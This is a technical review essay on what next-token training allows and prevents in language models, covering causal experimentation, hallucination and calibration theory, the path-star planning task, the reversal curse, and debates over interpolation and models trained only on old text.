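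Their experiments fit the conjecture better for the older models than for the newest one tested. They asked 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right, whereas always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but it may have seen the questions, because an earlier version of the paper was already online. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six of their questions about invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs. Encyclopedias don't cover these invented things, so the model had to apply a general rule to the facts in the question. It may well have learned the rule from text, but applying it to new cases is more than repeating what it has read.

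### Learning how to experiment

Knowing causes that other people have found is different from finding new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to find new causes from passive data alone. They trained a transformer to imitate recordings of an expert program that worked on systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. The expert first set each variable in turn to some value and observed the effect on the others. It then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most.

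The network was trained much like a language model, but to predict the expert's next action instead of the next token. In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act on new systems in which E depended most strongly on D. It performed nearly as well as possible, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlations did.

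The theorem allows this because the network got its information about the new systems from its own interventions. It had learned from the recordings how to get that information. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that watching the new systems during the test, without intervening, was not enough.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. In a text game, choosing an object earned a reward if the object was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, but the model wasn't told which of the three counted. It could change an object's features and see whether choosing an object then earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third feature counted, provided the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The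 researchers had selected examples that worked well on the first two features, and the game was very simple, so this is evidence that such learning is possible, but not that it is reliable.

One reply to Pearl is that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". For example, someone who only reads a scientific paper still learns the results of its experiments.

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) makes the bolder claim that next-token training itself works like experimenting. To find out which switch controls a light, you flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. Philosophers call this the method of difference. Pietsch argues that a language model does something similar when it learns, from a huge variety of texts, which changes in wording affect the next word. In "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", changing either "dog" or "German"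 would change the word that follows.

This is a plausible account of how a model learns which words matter for a prediction. But the method of difference finds causes only if everything else that might matter stays the same. An experimenter can usually arrange that, while a model has to learn from the texts as people wrote them. In the records of X and Y, the two change together whichever is the cause. Pietsch says that the structure a model learns will match the world if the training texts are "adequately chosen", and the argument depends mostly on that condition. Reports of real experiments can meet it, because the experimenters have already held the other circumstances fixed.

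### Tests on current models

The newest test, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), evaluates language models both on answering a causal question that someone has already posed and on working out what to investigate. The models studied simulated systems whose causal rules were hidden, and could either request ordinary observations or set variables to chosen values.

In the first part, the question named the variables, for instance by asking if one affected another. On 50 basic questions like this, nine of the 17 models reached at least 96% in at least one set-up. Harder tasks included listing all the causes of a variable and choosing a treatment that would help without harming a protected group. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of these harder tasks right in its best set-up. On a larger set of similar tasks, it got 49% when it had to guess without data.

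In the second part, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre had fallen, and the model had to find out why and recommend a fix. It had about 25 controls to choose from and could run 15 experiments. The controls had realistic names, but Chen and colleagues had assigned their effects at random, so a model couldn't succeed just by using causal facts from its training text. A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90% of the improvement of the best known fix. For full credit, the model also had to explain the cause.

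GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Gemini had scored 90% on the harder tasks in the first part, so a model can evidently be good at answering causal questions without being good at deciding what to test.

The share of working fixes, with or without a correct explanation, depended heavily on the kind of problem:

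| Problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

When a correlation runs opposite to the causal effect, as it did with the invented drug, a model that followed the correlation would move the control in the wrong direction. The models often avoided this error, so they were doing more than following correlations.

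The models were not expert experimenters, though. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them. It found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for choosing controls and doses at random. The program was poor at explaining causes. It also had an advantage over the models because it kept all its data in memory, while they had only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to go back over the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its rate of full credit rose from 41% to 56%.

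The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of cases, but they tried a working fix in only about half of their investigations. When they didn't, they were usually missing a second control or the right dose, which is a different failing from confusing correlation with causation. Claude Opus 5.5 had more trouble at the earlier stage, testing a relevant control in the helpful direction in only 44% of cases.

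Systems built on next-token prediction can therefore answer some questions about interventions, including ones whose answers were not in their training text. But the leading models also went through post-training, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the ability comes from next-token training.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI is "largely backward-looking and imitative", while human thinking looks forward and can produce something new. They think people can hold a belief that the existing data don't support, work out what would have to be true for it to be right, and run experiments that create new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Attempts at powered flight before 1903 had failed, and an inventor who only extrapolated from that record would have given up.

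Felin and Holweg also compare how people and models learn language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. Felin and Holweg estimate that the latest models in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, over 350,000 times as much. The comparison is good evidence that children learn differently from language models, but it doesn't show what a model can do after training.

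Other writers on business strategy make weaker versions of this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) treats reliance on past data as a risk, since a model might keep proposing conventional strategies. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) accepts that AI is weak at causal reasoning but objects to treating the question as yes or no. It distinguishes the tasks involved in making strategy from how much freedom an organisation gives an AI system to carry them out.

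Training data is backward-looking, but people's theories also draw on what they have seen and read. Felin and Holweg use "forward-looking" to describe choosing an experiment because of what it might reveal. Lampinen's network and the models that Chen and colleagues tested did this in a limited way, and their experiments produced new data. The contrast between models and people therefore holds for a model that can only read, but weakens once the model can act.

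Theory still matters for choosing experiments, as Pearl (2021) also argues in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*. To decide which experiment is worth running, an investigator needs some idea of what each one might show. Pearl therefore recommends combining data fitting with human-built models of how the data arise. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, people had already done part of this work, because they gave the models being tested a list of the controls they could change. The Wright brothers had no such list and had to work out for themselves what to vary.

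## Which errors does next-token training make likely?

Some of a model's mistakes are predictable from how it was trained. A model that closely matches the distribution of its training text will make up claims in place of facts that the text rarely mentions, and it may fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order it learned. Researchers have also traced errors on unusual tasks and simple route-finding problems to next-token training. These errors all depend on the data or the network as well as the objective, and changes to training can prevent many of them.

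### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration is only a minimal requirement. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

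Next-token training pushes a model toward calibration because the loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and assigns each answer a probability of 0.9, but only 70% of the answers are right. Its average loss is 0.76, and lowering those probabilities to 0.7 would reduce it to 0.61. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

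Good prediction can conflict with telling the truth. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a good predictor must give such sentences a fair amount of total probability. But when a model writes a new one, the sentence is almost certainly false, because no rule determines who ate what.

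### Turning writing into a yes-or-no question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general version of this by comparing two tasks, writing a text and judging whether a text is valid. They use "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false. Their argument starts by dividing all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. It then proceeds in three steps:

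1. Build a test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E.
2. Use the language model as a classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the answer is "valid". Otherwise the answer is "error".
3. Compare the classifier's mistakes on this test with the errors in the model's own writing.

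The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid texts. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

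The proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv is the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid examples that it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes these errors at least as often as the classifier accepts errors. A calibrated model must also write texts below the 1/|E| threshold as often as the classifier rejects valid examples. There are only |V| valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of what it writes below the threshold must be errors.

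If a person never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the classifier rejects them all. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies all the valid examples, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as random guessing.

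### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many facts a model has had no chance to learn, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday announcements, and 200 of them are about people who come up only once. Then about 20% of further announcements will be about people who haven't come up before. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

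The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum from 20% to about 19% with a billion training examples and perfect calibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so the estimate isn't far too low.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data reveals. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, but whether 572 is less than 120,523 is not, because a model can work it out from a rule. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Two other assumptions, that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each fact can be stated in only one way, make the theorem more conservative, since dropping them would tend to raise the error rate.

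The theorem doesn't explain every false statement. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears on many web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models may do so because they have too little capacity to store all the titles. The network can cause other errors too. In 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It received the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

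Invented birthdays, by contrast, come from the objective and the data together. The proof applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text in which many facts appear only once, regardless of the network's design or whether it predicts one token at a time.

### Declining to answer

The inequality allows a model to make no errors if δ is large. For example, a model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated because people seldom write that in the text it is trained to predict. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers the questions it can look up in a database or compute with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

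Post-training can therefore reduce these errors, but common tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for mistakes. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering.

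Post-training had not eliminated such errors in assistants by May 2025. When told to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. These examples don't provide an error rate for the models of late 2026.

### Likely answers and familiar tasks

Next-token training may also lead to errors on tasks where the question fully determines the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on such tasks when the right answer was likely text and when the task was common on the internet. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

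One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, although both are equally easy to decode by rule. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

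| GPT-4's task in 2023 | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Likely message: 51% | Unlikely message: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely result: 97% | Unlikely result: 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |

Bayes' rule suggests why this happens. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and its reading of the cipher favours the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times as likely at that point in a sentence, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 1. A perfect predictor wouldn't make this mistake, because exact decoding rules out every other word. The errors therefore occur because the network has learned the procedure only roughly, from data with few examples of it. The training objective helps explain why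 the errors lean toward answers that are more plausible as text.

Working in steps improves accuracy but does not remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested how well a model decodes ciphers when it writes out its reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if each extra step added a chance of error. But accuracy was still higher for likely messages, and it jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most steps.

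In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better on rare versions of tasks than the models tested originally. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens for second letters. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

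They then made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. So a weaker form of the effect survived in the best reasoning model of September 2024. That model is now more than two years old, so we can't use its scores to judge how large the effect is in current models. A system that writes and runs a short program for the cipher can avoid the effect altogether.

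### The path-star task

During next-token training, every input contains the real preceding tokens, even where the model would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it continues from its own tokens, and critics often point out that its errors can build up. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

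In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reply that this shows only how a model can fail to carry out a plan. If the model's predictions are good at each step, another program could check the text and go back to fix mistakes. They are more concerned that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning good predictions, and they designed the path-star task to demonstrate this problem.

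The task uses a graph, a set of numbered points joined by links, in which several arms lead out from one start. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine links in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers change from one graph to the next, so it can't learn that 8 is usually right. Teacher forcing splits this answer into four training pairs.

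| Part of the answer already given | Target | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Copy the start |
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the link that leads out of 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the link that leads out of 2 |

Only the second target requires the model to work out which arm leads to 7. For later targets, the input already contains part of the right arm, so the model can follow one link at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the first step has a loss of 1.10 on the second target and almost none on the others, so its average loss is about 0.27.

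Gradient descent has trouble lowering the loss any further. To get the first step right, the model must find that 2 leads to 7, then that 8 leads to 2. Learning only one of these steps doesn't lower the loss, because the model's answer is then no better than a guess. The model could have learned the steps separately from the later targets, but the shortcut already predicts those targets, so they provide almost no further training signal.

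Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. All three models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as they would by guessing, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

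The same networks solved the task when they had to write the path backwards, since each step is then a single lookup. They also solved some of the smaller graphs when trained without seeing the earlier parts of the answer. The networks were therefore capable of the task, and they failed because of the combination of teacher forcing and the form of the data.

### Changing what the model practises

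Frydenlund found that models trained to predict only the first step also failed, so the shortcut does harm by removing what the model could have learned from the other targets, not by interfering with the first step directly. But the form of the data mattered a great deal. When the question came before the graph and the links within each arm stayed in order, ordinary next-token training succeeded in every trial with up to five arms.

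*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) goes further and disputes that the task reveals a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Small transformers could learn the task, with the links fully shuffled, after any of several changes to their training. These included masking or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens, mixing graphs of different sizes, and asking for paths to points partway along an arm. In the example, a question about the path from 4 to 2 requires tracing back only one link, so it teaches part of the full solution.

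In another experiment, the models had to begin by listing each arm's first point with its end point. They could identify both sets of points but couldn't pair them up, even though this requires only following links. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in reconstructing the arms, not in planning. This is a good reason not to treat the task as a general test of planning. However, the remedies worked less well on larger graphs, so they don't show that next-token training finds such solutions reliably.

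*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the training text, inserting a later part of the path between special markers as a hint before the difficult step. In the example, the text would become 4, then 2 in markers, then 8, 2, 7. The model can find 2 by looking up what leads to 7, and then find 8 by looking up what leads to 2. On graphs with 20 short arms, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote the path without the hint. On graphs with two longer arms of ten points each, the model succeeded 91% of the time, but only when it first wrote its own hint.

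Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead. From the same input, the model predicts the next token and one or more tokens after it, using a separate output layer for each. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tried this on graphs with two arms of five points. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however much data they used, but reached 100% with half a million examples when the model was trained to predict one extra token. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time.

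Huang and colleagues prove for a simplified two-layer transformer that the extra target trains the first layer to find the goal, so the second layer can follow the link back from it. Multi-token prediction also helps when there is no shortcut to block. On trees that branch at every step, it usually did better than next-token training, though next-token training made some progress. On 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

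In next-latent prediction, a small second network uses the transformer's current internal state (the list of numbers in its last layer) and the next token to predict the next internal state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, prove that if next-token and next-latent prediction are both perfect, each internal state contains everything in the preceding text that helps predict the rest, which makes it a belief state in the sense used by Shai and colleagues. Their networks solved nearly all the path-star graphs in three sizes, including seven arms of seven points, while multi-token prediction did not succeed on all three.

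The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 59.2% with next-latent prediction and 58.8% without it, and the model trained with it was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Planning failures of the path-star kind may therefore have little effect on these tests, or the benefit may appear only in larger models.

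### A graph stored in the parameters

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) later found a version of the task that next-token training solves easily. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they used one large graph throughout and trained the network on every link in it, so that it stored the graph in its parameters and didn't need to read it from the input. They also trained it to give the first step toward the ends of 75% of the arms, and tested it on the rest.

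In some cases, the network reached 100% accuracy on the unseen arms of graphs with as many as 50,000 points. This is surprising because the researchers trained it only on the first step of each path, and some paths were ten links long.

The explanation is that the network's lists of numbers for points on the same arm became similar during training, so it can pick the first step whose list best matches the goal's. If it stored each link as a separate entry in a table, it would have to look up one link after another to get from the end of an arm to its beginning. The similarity appeared even when the researchers trained the network only on single links. They rule out several obvious explanations, such as a lack of room for a table, but do not establish why it happens.

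The path-star failure therefore arises when the training data allow a shortcut for most of the answer and nothing in training teaches the steps needed for the rest. It isn't a general limit on models trained by next-token prediction. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on this one task, and larger language models can sometimes plan ahead, as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. A model that reasons before answering can also write the path backwards first, which turns the hard step into a series of easy ones. Some developers have also changed the training objective, for example by using multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem could lead to stories with contrived endings, but they didn't test this.

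### "A is B" and "B is A"

A model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may be able to name the country whose capital is Paris but not the capital of France. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. It occurs when the training text always mentions the two things in the same order.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly raises the probability of B after A. It doesn't directly train the model to predict A after B. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the second probability from the first:

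P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

But to use this formula, a network would have to evaluate every possible A, and next-token training does not train it to do so. If B never comes first in the training text, the training loss is the same whatever the model predicts after B. The data don't determine that prediction, just as three points on a line don't determine a curve's value at x = 4.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, tested this with made-up pairs in which the key and the value were each several tokens long. After next-token training, a model recalled the value from the key 100% of the time and the key from the value 0% of the time. They got the same two scores with 10,000 fictional biographies when they asked the model for a person's birth date given the name, and for the name given the birth date.

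Training on a reversed copy of every text didn't help. If each name has two tokens, reversing the text also reverses the name, so the model learns to produce "Curie Marie". Reversing the order of names while keeping each name intact did solve the task with keys and values. But many relations don't hold both ways, so this can cause a different error, such as inferring from "Alice is Bob's parent" that Bob is Alice's parent. Without a marker to show which texts were reversed, a model trained this way made such errors 44% of the time, and with a marker it made none.

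Kitouni and colleagues also tried masked prediction. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens, as BERT does, gave poor results in both directions, because it often didn't hide a whole name at once. When the share varied at random from almost nothing to almost everything, the model scored 100% in both directions on keys and values. On the biographies, it recalled 68% of names from birth dates. Results were similar when all the methods used the same kind of network, so the errors come from the objective and the order of the data, not the network's design.

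These remedies may not give a model a single, reversible record of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two forms of masked training on four tests of reversal. A model could reverse "A is B" only if its training had explicitly made it predict A. Its internal representations suggested that it stored "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries, so it had probably learned each direction from its own examples.

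The reversal curse still affects new networks trained to predict next tokens. In their 2026 experiments with a stored graph, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include every link in both directions to get good results on large graphs. Chatbots are less likely to show the curse on famous facts, because web pages state those in both orders, but it should matter more for obscure facts. For example, a database of football players may always give the name before the nationality and position. A model trained on it could describe any player when given the name, but might invent names when asked which players fit a description.

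## Does training on the past confine a model to what the past contains?

A model trained on old data can respond well to inputs unlike any in that data, and it can outperform every person whose work it learned from. The common argument that it can only fill the gaps between its examples relies on a geometric idea that poorly predicts when models succeed. A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see if it makes the discovery. People have begun to build such models, but the models are still too weak for the result to mean much.

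### Filling gaps and going beyond them

Interpolation estimates values between known data points, and extrapolation estimates values beyond them. Suppose a program has the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on the curve y = x², and joins them with straight lines. At x = 2.5 it outputs 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. If it extends the last line to x = 10, it outputs 44, but the true value is 100. Many neural networks also compute functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. Far enough from the data, these functions continue in a straight line whatever the true curve does.

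The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known defender of the view that deep learning generalises by interpolation. On this view, a network is a smooth curve, and training examples on either side of a new input limit the values the curve can take there. Nothing in the data limits the curve beyond the examples. More data and more parameters make it more accurate in the region the data cover, but some inputs will still fall outside that region. If this applies to language models, they can blend what people have already written but can't produce a really new idea. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) gives the most definite version of this claim, limiting novelty to "interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus".

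### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment that joins them, and for three it is a triangle. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the convex hull to define interpolation and extrapolation precisely. A prediction is interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation if it doesn't.

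If each input is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training input to the largest. With 1,000 training inputs, a new one from the same distribution falls outside only if it is the smallest or largest of all 1,001, which has a probability of 0.2%. If each input instead consists of 1,000 unrelated measurements, a new input can lie in the hull only if it is within the range on every measurement, which has a probability of 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. Even an input within every range will probably be outside the hull, because the hull fills only a small part of the box that these ranges define.

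Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem from 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so it would take about 10⁴⁵⁹ training photographs, and the dataset has 50,000. The required numbers are so large because nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume is close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. In 100 dimensions, over 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 5% of its radius.

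Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested images from CIFAR, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and became negligible long before they included the whole picture. To check whether a trained network rearranges images so that new ones fall between old ones, they repeated the test on the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image, using only a few randomly chosen features at a time.

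| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 features, almost every new image would be outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, and that the distance outside the hull is significant but limited.

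### What counts as between

Networks classify such images very well, so they don't always fail on inputs outside the hull. They can also fail on inputs inside it, as the wiggly curves through three points on a line showed.

A defender of the interpolation view can reply that the hull is the wrong way to define interpolation. However many points we choose on a circle, any other point on the circle lies outside the polygon they form, even though it lies between two of them along the circle. Real photographs may likewise lie on a curved surface inside the space of all possible pictures, and Chollet's version of the argument concerns positions along that surface. The reply is fair, and the results of Balestriero and colleagues don't refute it. Some of their artificial data lay along a single curve, and new points on that curve still usually fell outside the hull once it wound through enough dimensions.

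However, the reply makes the claim much less of a limit, because which examples count as neighbours now depends on a representation that the network learns. A comet passing the sun once is nothing like a planet going round it if you compare only the shapes of their orbits, but under Newton's law both are cases of the same force at different distances and speeds. If interpolation includes cases that are close together only in terms of a law of nature, a system restricted to interpolation could still do a great deal of science. The claim is testable only if its defender says which inputs lie outside the examples before seeing whether the model succeeds.

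Whether extrapolation works also depends on the function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can be reliable for certain smooth functions of many variables, if the new inputs aren't too far outside the data. For a function of one variable, the error can fall exponentially within the range of the data as data are added, but outside it the error falls only as a power law, so doubling the data divides it by a fixed number. With infinitely many variables, the error follows a power law both inside and outside the range, though it may fall more slowly outside. The paper calls this a blessing of high dimensionality. The guarantee applies only to functions with the assumed smoothness, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

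These results all concern numerical inputs such as images. It is even less clear what the hull would be for text, because most new sentences contain only words that already appear in the training data.

### One circuit and a general conclusion

Kimuya and colleagues published their paper in November 2026. They say that a task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon", where it can't perform reliably, if the task meets any one of three conditions:

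- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
- The task needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't include.
- It concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training text ends.

Their test used a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a model of the "GPT-5.2 class" to write a program that would generate measurements of the circuit. In one version the model received only the basic voltages and currents, and in another the full experimental procedure. They compared the generated measurements with those from a real circuit.

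The generated data were poor. In a real experiment, voltage and current each have their own measurement noise, so they never match Ohm's law exactly. The mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real data but 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is zero apart from rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, the program produced extreme outliers and kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it missed the range in which the diodes matter. These checks would help detect invented data.

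Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't go beyond their training data in the way that discovery requires. Their experiment is far too narrow to support that conclusion, since it used one circuit and one class of model. It also tested whether a model can make up realistic measurements, which scientists aren't supposed to do either. They find out how a sensor behaves by testing it. Leaving the noise out of the simulation was a real mistake, but a programmer could correct it in a line or two.

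The three conditions are a bigger problem. Kimuya and colleagues argue that the circuit lies outside the hull because no weighted average of textbook descriptions of resistors, diodes and noise would reproduce it. But by that standard, nearly every new photograph also lies outside the hull, and networks classify those correctly. The condition about time excludes almost any discovery, because a new theory always comes after the existing text. It would also have excluded the open problems in mathematics that AI systems solved in 2026.

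They accept that a model connected to a physics simulator could cross the horizon, but say it would no longer be a pure language model. So their conclusion applies at most to models without such tools.

### Models trained only on old text

It is hard to tell whether a modern chatbot has worked something out or read it somewhere. A model trained only on text from before some date avoids this problem in principle. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest such models (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

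Levine and colleagues first measured how well talkie predicted text about historical events. They computed its loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This rise would be expected if talkie's training text ends in 1930. But the loss covers every word in a description, so both new vocabulary and unexpected events raise it, and the result doesn't show how well talkie could have forecast what happened.

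In another test, models trained on old text had to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt contained a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. They did far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

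The best of these solutions involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes the result. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts the model could also have made this one-character change by luck. The test shows that a model can so far do only a little with a kind of text that didn't exist when its training data were written.

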